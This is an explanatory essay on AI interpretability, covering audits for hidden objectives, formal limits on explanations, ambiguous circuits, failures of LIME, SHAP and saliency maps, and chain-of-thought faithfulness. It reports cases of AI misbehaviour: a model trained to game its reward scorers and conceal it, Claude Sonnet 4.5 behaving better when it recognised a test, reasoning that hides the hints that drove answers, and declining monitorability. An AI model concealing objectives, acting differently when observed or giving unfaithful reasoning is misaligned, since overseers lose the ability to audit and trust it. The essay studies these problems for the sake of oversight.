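Developers already use mechanistic evidence in audits. For a practice audit described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams had so much more access, the exercise is clearer evidence for giving auditors deeper access than for any particular method.

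Anthropic used such methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The model behaved well in safety tests but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found internal features related to fake or suspicious situations, some of which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. This finding is valuable for deciding whether to release a model because ordinary testing could not easily have shown it, and the researchers found it without a complete account of the network.

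Monitoring needs even less understanding. A linear probe like the one that beat the autoencoders at Google DeepMind can check every request while the model is running, with little extra computation. The hospital could train one on a few hundred cases in which experts disagreed with the model about confusion, and use it to send similar cases to a clinician. The probe would not explain the errors. Barez and colleagues caution that finding information in a network's activations does not settle what one can legitimately conclude from it. For example, a probe may detect that the patient is elderly even if the model never uses her age to answer the question about confusion.

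Barez and colleagues think mechanistic evidence complements tests of behaviour. They are unsure whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures that such tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only while it is observed. They also warn of false confidence, because people may act on a partial or mistaken account. An attribution graph of the decision about the 78-year-old woman would look convincing whether its error terms accounted for 5% of the answer or 60%. A hospital or regulator that receives such a graph should ask for that percentage and for the result of an intervention on the original model.

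## Are there limits that better tools would not remove?

Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they traced, and better tools could raise that share. It is less clear whether any tool could fully explain a language model. A full explanation might be impossible, too long for anyone to follow, or short enough to follow but not yet found. The failures of current methods are consistent with all three possibilities.

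Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a model's code and weights already describe its behaviour completely, though they are far too long for anyone to read. A complete account is therefore possible, and the formal results mostly concern whether a much shorter one could be exact and how hard it would be to find.

### Short accounts and exact accounts

The usual measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity. For a model f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to state a simple theorem about any explanation g that also predicts outputs:

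if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the model. If g matched f everywhere, the program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). Any explanation much simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. This is a more precise form of Rudin's argument about imitations.

The theorem does not show how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a model reads a million possible records and follows one rule, "yes if the notes mention disorientation", except in 1,000 records where it gives the opposite answer for no common reason. The rule fits on one line and is right 99.9% of the time. An exact account must also list the exceptions, for example as 1,000 six-digit record numbers. Because the exceptions have no pattern, even the best code would typically shorten that list by less than half,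 so the list would still take up nearly all of the account.

Suzuki and Wang add the model's performance to the trade-off. For a prompt x and a response y, they prove:

−log Q(y | x) + |e| + 2 log(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the response, so the first term is small when the model predicts the response well. The explanation e must be exact, meaning that a computer could use it to calculate the probability of every possible response to that prompt, and |e| is its length in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the prompt into the response. If that program is 10,000 bits long and the first term is 2,000, an exact explanation needs roughly 8,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters. Averaged over many prompts, the inequality means that a model cannot perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both short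 and completely faithful.

This limit is weaker than it sounds. A program can always print the response directly, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of the response, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. For the hospital's component, which answers "yes" or "no", the minimum length is close to zero.

Rao's theorem could set a much higher limit for an account of the whole model, but nobody can calculate K(f) for a language model. The belief that K(f) is very large is based on past experience, since short programs have never written good text and large models do. Suzuki and Wang call their version of this belief a hypothesis. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, but do not settle how faithful a partial explanation can be.

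### The cost of finding a small circuit

Even if a short account exists, someone has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. One problem they studied is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons, meaning one that produces the network's output on that input when every other neuron is off.

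Finding a circuit in a network is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. A computer can try all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons one by one, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to try.

The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the model on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit can then take too long. A hundred yes-or-no inputs, for example, have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues found that the problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be nearly the smallest.

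These are worst-case results. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, as most computer scientists believe, then every fast method fails on some networks, but those may not be the networks that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems because the cases they meet have helpful structure, and the one-input version of circuit finding can be translated into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs cover simple layered networks, which are one part of a transformer.

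An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method that finds, for one input, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one neuron known to be essential but may include many that do nothing. They argue that a popular automated tool, which removes one component at a time, succeeds because it solves this easier problem. That would also explain why the tool's circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

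### Several circuits for one answer

A tiny network shows why even a perfect search might not settle how a model works. It comes from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, with hospital labels added here. The network receives two facts, whether the patient is old and whether she is disoriented, and has six nodes:

- v1 is 1 if she is disoriented.
- v2 and v3 are each 1 if she is old.
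- v4 and v5 are each 1 if exactly one of the two facts is true.
- v6 is always 0.

The output is "yes" if an odd number of nodes are 1. The table compares the whole network with two of its circuits, which apply the same odd-number rule to fewer nodes.

| Old | Disoriented | v1 | v2 | v4 | Circuit {v1} | Circuit {v2, v4} | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
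| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

Both circuits match the network on every input, and no node can be removed from either without losing that match, but they imply incompatible explanations. In {v1}, the answer comes directly from disorientation, without using age, while {v2, v4} combines the patient's age with a comparison of the two facts. An auditor checking whether the system considers age would reach a different conclusion depending on which circuit they examined.

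Switching nodes off in the whole network doesn't show which circuit to choose. Without v1, the output is always "no", and without v2, it is wrong for every old patient. The full network therefore needs both nodes, although each belongs to a circuit that works without the other node. A tool that removed one node at a time would discard v6 and then stop, because removing any of the other five changes the output. The list of six nodes fully describes the network, and the ambiguity arises when someone picks a few of them and presents those as the explanation.

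Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit that could do this alone, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each chose the right name every time. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, over 92% of the second remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing.

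However, a search that tries many combinations may assemble a circuit that can do the task but isn't how the model normally does it. In the replication of the weight-sparse models, for example, pruning produced a working circuit for a nonsense rule. Chen and colleagues have shown that the usual tests accept several circuits, which is enough to undermine any claim to have found *the* circuit. Their evidence that GPT-2 normally uses all of these circuits is weaker, because the search may have assembled some of them.

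*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration from Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To see how much of such a group is needed, Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested every subset. Copying in the neurons' activity from a simpler question changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

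Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, explanations will be most ambiguous for borderline cases such as "muddled since yesterday".

In a separate test on capital cities, switching off 12 neurons cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, so they did not explain why it chose a particular capital.

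Other work points to more stable structure. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections destroyed four models' ability to handle the difference between living and non-living things. This is good evidence that those connections matter, but the six-node network shows that a network can have necessary parts and still contain several sufficient circuits. Results also depend on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were stable but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but unstable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

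### Amodei's bet

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for continuing interpretability research. He wants a test for AI models, similar to an MRI scan, that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He argues that watching a model's behaviour is unreliable for this purpose because a deceptive model would try to behave well. Developers would scan a model, correct the problems they found and scan it again to check the result.

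Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of getting it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared even this might be too slow, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. So far, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less.

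By December 2026, researchers had made only partial progress. Anthropic had used internal features to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, the kind of finding Amodei hoped for. But Google DeepMind's team had turned from full reverse-engineering to narrower problems. In November, Barez and colleagues warned that the gap between models' capabilities and researchers' understanding may widen as models grow. Anthropic would need a large advance within about a year to meet its goal. The longer bet runs until 2030 to 2035, so it is too early to judge.

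### The case against the ambition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph. Their argument, an informal version of Rao's theorem, is that if this were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

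More importantly, they argue that much of a model's complexity is needed for rare cases where no simple rule works, and that a summary leaves out exactly those cases. Those cases are often the risky ones. If the 1,000 exceptions in the earlier example were the patients whom the model misjudged most dangerously, a summary that was right 99.9% of the time could miss all of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into mechanistic work and more into representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, and Amodei's company has invested heavily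 in mechanistic work.

The argument about rare cases is a convincing objection to a general summary, but many questions can be answered without one. Lindsey and colleagues learned something definite about one answer from their experiment with Texas and California, without a theory of the whole model. However, such partial accounts depend on someone asking the right question, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

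People could use AI systems to investigate far more questions about a model than they could by hand. Amodei expects to automate the search for what may be millions of circuits, and Goodfire already uses agents to study individual neurons. A description with a billion entries would be too long to read, but it could still be useful to search. Automation therefore helps people use very long descriptions as well as find new ones. The hardest searches would still be hard, though, and people would need independent ways to test what the agents reported.

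Complexity alone is not a reason to give up on interpretability, because other sciences explain complex systems at a level that suits the question. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott use this example to support representation engineering, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about which level to study. But a pattern across thousands of neurons that represents "honesty" is also a summary, and it too may fail in the rare situations where honesty matters most.

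### How much understanding a decision needs

A hospital, patient or regulator could ask for three different standards of understanding, and the formal results affect each differently.

| Standard | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the whole model | How it would read any possible note | If the model is complex, an exact account is too long, and checking a circuit on every input is very hard |
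| An account of one decision | Why it counted "muddled" as confusion | Small circuits can be hard to find, and several may fit |
| Proof that one fault is absent | Age never changes the confusion finding | The claim is short, but the proof must cover every relevant input |

No single decision requires an account of the whole model. The clinician and the 78-year-old woman need to know about one answer, and the theorems about length hardly matter for that. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to one prompt instead of its performance on a whole task. Because several circuits may fit, the hospital should report what each intervention did instead of presenting one diagram as the reason. For example, another team can check the claim that the answer stayed the same when the hospital suppressed the features for old age.

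A regulator might care more about ruling out a particular fault, and finding one clean circuit is not enough to do that. In the six-node network, an auditor who stopped at {v1} would report that age plays no part. The output never depends on age, but only because the other nodes' signals cancel out. If an update disabled v3, the network would start to misjudge old patients.

Verification software can prove some properties of small networks, but it cannot yet handle leading language models. Given a range of inputs and a forbidden output, it either proves that no input in the range can produce that output or reports that one might. Hadad and colleagues used it to find circuits in small image networks whose output was certain to stay close to the full network's under any slight change to the image. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that an ordinary method found by testing samples had this property,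 depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than half a second for the ordinary method.

The hospital can rule out some faults without studying the network, by withholding information from the model as Drexler proposed.

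## Do explanations produced after the fact describe what the model did?

A hospital that cannot inspect the inner workings of its language model can still get a post-hoc explanation of each answer, either from a separate method such as LIME or from the model itself. Many of these explanations accurately describe something narrow, such as how the output changes when a certain word is removed. But they mislead people who read them as accounts of how the model reached its answer, and several popular methods have failed tests much less demanding than giving such an account.

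### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. Applied to a patient's notes, it works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the notes, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to "confusion: yes".
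3. Give the copies most like the original the greatest weight.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts those probabilities from a small number of words.

The formula g minimises this sum over the copies z:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the black box's output, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets about 37% as much weight as the original. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 for the full entry, 0.3 without "muddled", 0.8 without "yesterday" and 0.2 without either. The formula is then 0.2, plus 0.6 for "muddled", plus 0.1 for "yesterday", which fits all four cases exactly.

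A linear formula fits badly when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.05 for the phrase "no longer confused" in a patient's notes. Deleting "no longer" raises the probability to 0.95, but deleting "confused" or the whole phrase leaves it at 0.05. The best linear formula for these four cases, weighted equally, gives "confused" +0.45 and "no longer" −0.45. It predicts 0.275 for the full phrase instead of 0.05, and its weight for "confused" suggests that the word raised the probability, although deleting it from this patient's notes changes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear formula where the model is highly nonlinear, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits.

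LIME's explanations also depend on chance and on its settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random copies as a source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same patient can highlight different words. The user also has to choose σ and the number of words, and no theory determines the right values.

### Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a more principled way to divide a prediction among its inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP credits each input with the average amount it adds to the prediction across every order in which the inputs could be added.

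Suppose a risk score is 10 for a patient with neither of two factors, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 20, and adding B then raises it by 30. Adding B first raises it by 10, and adding A then raises it by 40. A's average contribution is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30, and B's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. These averages sum to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60.

The split hides the fact that the factors reinforce each other. Separately they would add 20 and 10, which makes 30, so the remaining 20 points come from the combination. The Shapley values share those points equally and show no trace of them. Two quite different models would produce the same explanation:

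| How the factors combine | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values (A, B) | Fall in the score if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30, 20 | 40 |
| They simply add up | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30, 20 | 30 |
| They overlap | 10 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 30, 20 | 20 |

A doctor deciding whether to treat factor A would want the last column, which the Shapley values do not determine.

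For M inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee stated that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this one has three properties. The numbers must sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline (local accuracy). An absent input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's number must not fall (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulated some of the definitions to prove the result formally. The theorem does not establish that a single number per input is enough to describe a model.

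Exact calculation is usually impractical. Five findings have only 32 subsets, but a 500-word note has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, and that the general-purpose version of SHAP avoids solving it by sampling and by assuming that inputs are independent. To estimate a prediction without a patient's age, for instance, the software fills in the ages of other patients. It may then query the model about a 19-year-old with advanced dementia who lives in a nursing home, and the model's prediction for that invented patient affects the explanation for the real one.

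The values also depend on the comparison group. For an additive score such as CURB-65, an input's Shapley value is its points minus the average points for that input in the group, if the inputs are independent. The 78-year-old woman's confusion therefore has a value of 0.8 if a fifth of the group are confused and 0.2 if four-fifths are, though the patient and the scoring rule are the same.

### Counterfactual explanations and saliency maps

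A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell search for the input x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the result the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from their real record. A large λ gives more weight to reaching that result, while the d term keeps the change small. For the 78-year-old woman, a counterfactual might be that the model would have answered "no" if the nurse had written "tired" instead of "muddled".

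Anyone who can query the model can easily verify a claim of this kind by running the altered record. But there are usually many changes that would alter the decision, and whoever designs the method chooses among them. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021), a bank's algorithm refused a woman a loan that it would have granted to a man with the same record. Her counterfactual explanations covered only the size and length of the loan, since she could change those. The explanations were true of the model, but she could not have discovered the discrimination from them, because a version of the algorithm that ignored gender came with exactly the same ones.

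Saliency maps are used most often for images. The basic version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the most influential pixels. The same calculation can highlight words in a patient's notes. Other versions combine these sensitivities with the pixel values or keep only the positive signals as they pass back through the network. These refinements tend to make the map look sharper, but some make it less faithful to what the model did.

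### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

If a saliency map shows what a trained network learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recalculated the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could not have learned what the labelled objects looked like.

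When the model's upper layers became random, the basic gradient maps changed as they should, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions. Maps from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals, barely changed. They still outlined the bird or dog in the photograph, much as edge-detection software does without learning anything about either animal. A viewer would find such a map convincing because it traces the object, even though the outline describes the photograph rather than the model.

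Similar failures have occurred with medical images. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest x-rays. Five failed the random-weights test on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on images of pneumonia. The study's criteria also included locating the abnormality and giving consistent maps for networks trained in the same way. Every method failed at least one of the criteria.

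A method can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the task can confound the result. When the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the object, so one would expect similar maps. On simple tasks designed to avoid this problem, some of the original conclusions did not hold. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

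### Methods that disagree, and models that deceive them

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images. One measure was the share of the most important inputs that two methods had in common. If one method's top three for a patient are age, urea and breathing rate, and another's are age, blood pressure and temperature, the agreement is one-third. The study also measured whether methods agreed on the order of the inputs and on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

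Explanation methods often disagreed, and 84% of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they often encountered this in their work. Participants in a further study mostly resolved disagreements by rule of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew best. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value compares the patient with a whole group. But a hospital that reports "the reason" for a decision has usually chosen one of several explanations, and the patient would have no way of knowing.

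LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person, and someone who wants to hide the model's behaviour can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that behaved differently on real and artificial records. One such model predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants in the COMPAS data. For records that looked artificial, it used an irrelevant input that the researchers had added. LIME ranked race as the most important input for an undisguised version of the model, but ranked the irrelevant input first for the disguised version. The deception also worked on SHAP, though less consistently.

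Most hospitals have no reason to expect a supplier to do this. The experiment matters to them mainly because it exposes a weakness also found in models that weren't built to deceive. Any model can behave oddly on records unlike its training data, and explanations that rely on such records describe that behaviour along with what the model does for real patients.

### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

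*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more basic limit on any method that is both complete and linear, and better sampling would not remove it. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if its explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, another popular method, which adds up sensitivities along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

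Suppose a model's only input is breathing rate, its average prediction is 30, and it predicts 50 for a patient who breathes 24 times a minute. A complete method must assign +20 to the breathing rate. But at 25 breaths a minute, one such model might predict 52 and another 48. The explanation is the same for both, so it cannot show whether faster breathing would raise or lower the prediction for this patient.

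The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Imagine an auditor who uses attributions to decide whether a model has some property near a given case, such as responding to a small change in one input. The sensitivity of this test is the share of models with the property that it detects, and its specificity is the share of models without it that it clears. For sufficiently flexible classes of model, the theorem gives a worst-case guarantee of no more than:

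sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. An auditor who always reports the property achieves 1 + 0.

The theorem concerns what the attributions guarantee when nothing else is known about the model. If the model is nearly linear around the patient, a positive attribution may well indicate the right direction, but the auditor would need separate evidence of that near-linearity. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose numbers need not add up to the prediction, but LIME still has the weaknesses already described. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model about that. In the example, running the model once at 25 breaths a minute answers the question.

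### What later work has repaired

Researchers have fixed several of these problems individually. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to calculate exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, along with values for pairs of inputs. For the risk score above, the pair values show that A contributes 20, B contributes 10 and the combination contributes 20, which the original split hid. But a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs to check, and groups of three or more can interact too.

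*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) replaces the assumption that inputs are independent with estimates of which values occur together. The software then stops generating implausible cases, such as 19-year-olds in nursing homes. However, an input the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. For example, a postcode might get a large value even though the model doesn't use postcodes. That value would be useful to someone studying patterns in the data, but it would be wrong as a description of the model.

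Slack and colleagues addressed the random variation in LIME by developing versions of LIME and SHAP that attach a margin of uncertainty to each number (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, 2021). A user can then see whether "muddled" really outranks "yesterday" or whether more samples are needed. Carmichael and Scheirer addressed deception by detecting when a model treats the artificial records unusually and removing the suspicious records (*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, 2023).

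These repairs help each method compute its intended quantity more accurately, but a sum of contributions still does not describe the steps inside the network. The impossibility theorem also still applies to the improved versions that remain complete and linear.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which seems to avoid reducing an explanation to one number per input. A user can also ask why the model did not choose another answer, then follow up. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) saw this as a chance to broaden interpretability, but they warned that such explanations are extremely prone to error, especially when the model writes them after its answer.

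Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that answered the question about Dallas, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but it did not match the computation the researchers had found. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from human explanations of it.

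A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards because it can help to cause the answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only limited computation in one step. For harder problems, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input to the next step, as a person might when doing long multiplication. Even so, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) judged it unclear in *Explainability of Large Language Models* whether the reasoning models give is faithful to their output.

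In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer often changed on some tasks, so it did depend on the text. On other tasks the model nearly always gave the same answer, so the written steps were largely unnecessary. Larger models tended to depend less on the text on most of the tasks.

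### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can also test written reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one condition, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. These biases reduced accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers then read 426 explanations for answers that matched the bias, and only one mentioned it. The others gave reasons based on the content of the question, some of which would have persuaded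 a reader who did not know the right answer.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and counted only the cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. Chua and Evans ran a similar comparison that year in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

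| Experiment | Model | Reasoning that mentioned the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 | 1 of 426 |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek V3, without reasoning training | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek R1 | 59% |

The two figures for DeepSeek R1 differ by 20 points because the experiments used different hints and scoring, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. The comparison within Chua and Evans's study is more reliable and suggests that reasoning training made a large difference.

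Chen, Benton and colleagues found that the reasoning was less faithful on harder questions. It was also longer when it omitted the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful explanations averaged 2,064 words or word fragments, and its faithful ones 1,439. A clinician who took length as a sign of care would therefore be misled. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

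In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints, which are an artificial influence. They asked models whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped, and did the same with other comparisons. Some models consistently answered "yes" to both questions and justified each answer with different facts. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model had mentioned planted hints only a quarter of the time, so a model can almost never show one kind of unfaithfulness and still have a serious problem with another.

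Newer tests measure how much a reader can infer from the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines three kinds of test, one of which changes the input much as the planted hints do. *The First Few Tokens Matter*, an October 2026 study of 12 models, uses tests from this collection. A second language model reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer and predicts whether a hint influenced that answer. This standard is more forgiving than requiring the reasoning to mention the hint, because an oddly convenient argument for option C may reveal the hint's influence without mentioning it.

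### When the reasoning need not appear at all

A model is less likely to write down a step that it can do without writing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint stated the answer plainly, models could use it without mentioning it. When METR disguised the answer so that using the hint took a complicated calculation, the models nearly always wrote the calculation out.

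*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer, two questions that such results can blur. A model that must write out a calculation reveals its steps, but the text may still omit what made it choose that calculation.

The hospital's task is at the unfavourable end of this range because a capable model can easily decide whether "muddled since yesterday" counts as confusion. It could reach "yes" in a single step and then write three sentences about the daughter's remark. To find out whether those sentences affected the answer, the hospital would have to alter them and see whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues did.

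Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models were better at this if they had lower perplexity after initial training, and that some changes to network design also helped. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

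The study measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which only indirectly shows what they leave out when they do write it. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect for this reason, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Evidence from released models supports this expectation. In September, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers thought OpenAI's newest model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Explanations based on written reasoning will therefore probably cover less and less of what produced the answer, unless developers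 train models to counter this trend.

### Should language models get credit for explaining decisions?

People also use language models to explain decisions that other people made. A hospital might ask one why its doctors admitted some patients with a score of 2 and sent others home. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers have been too quick to accept such accounts. The argument separates three achievements:

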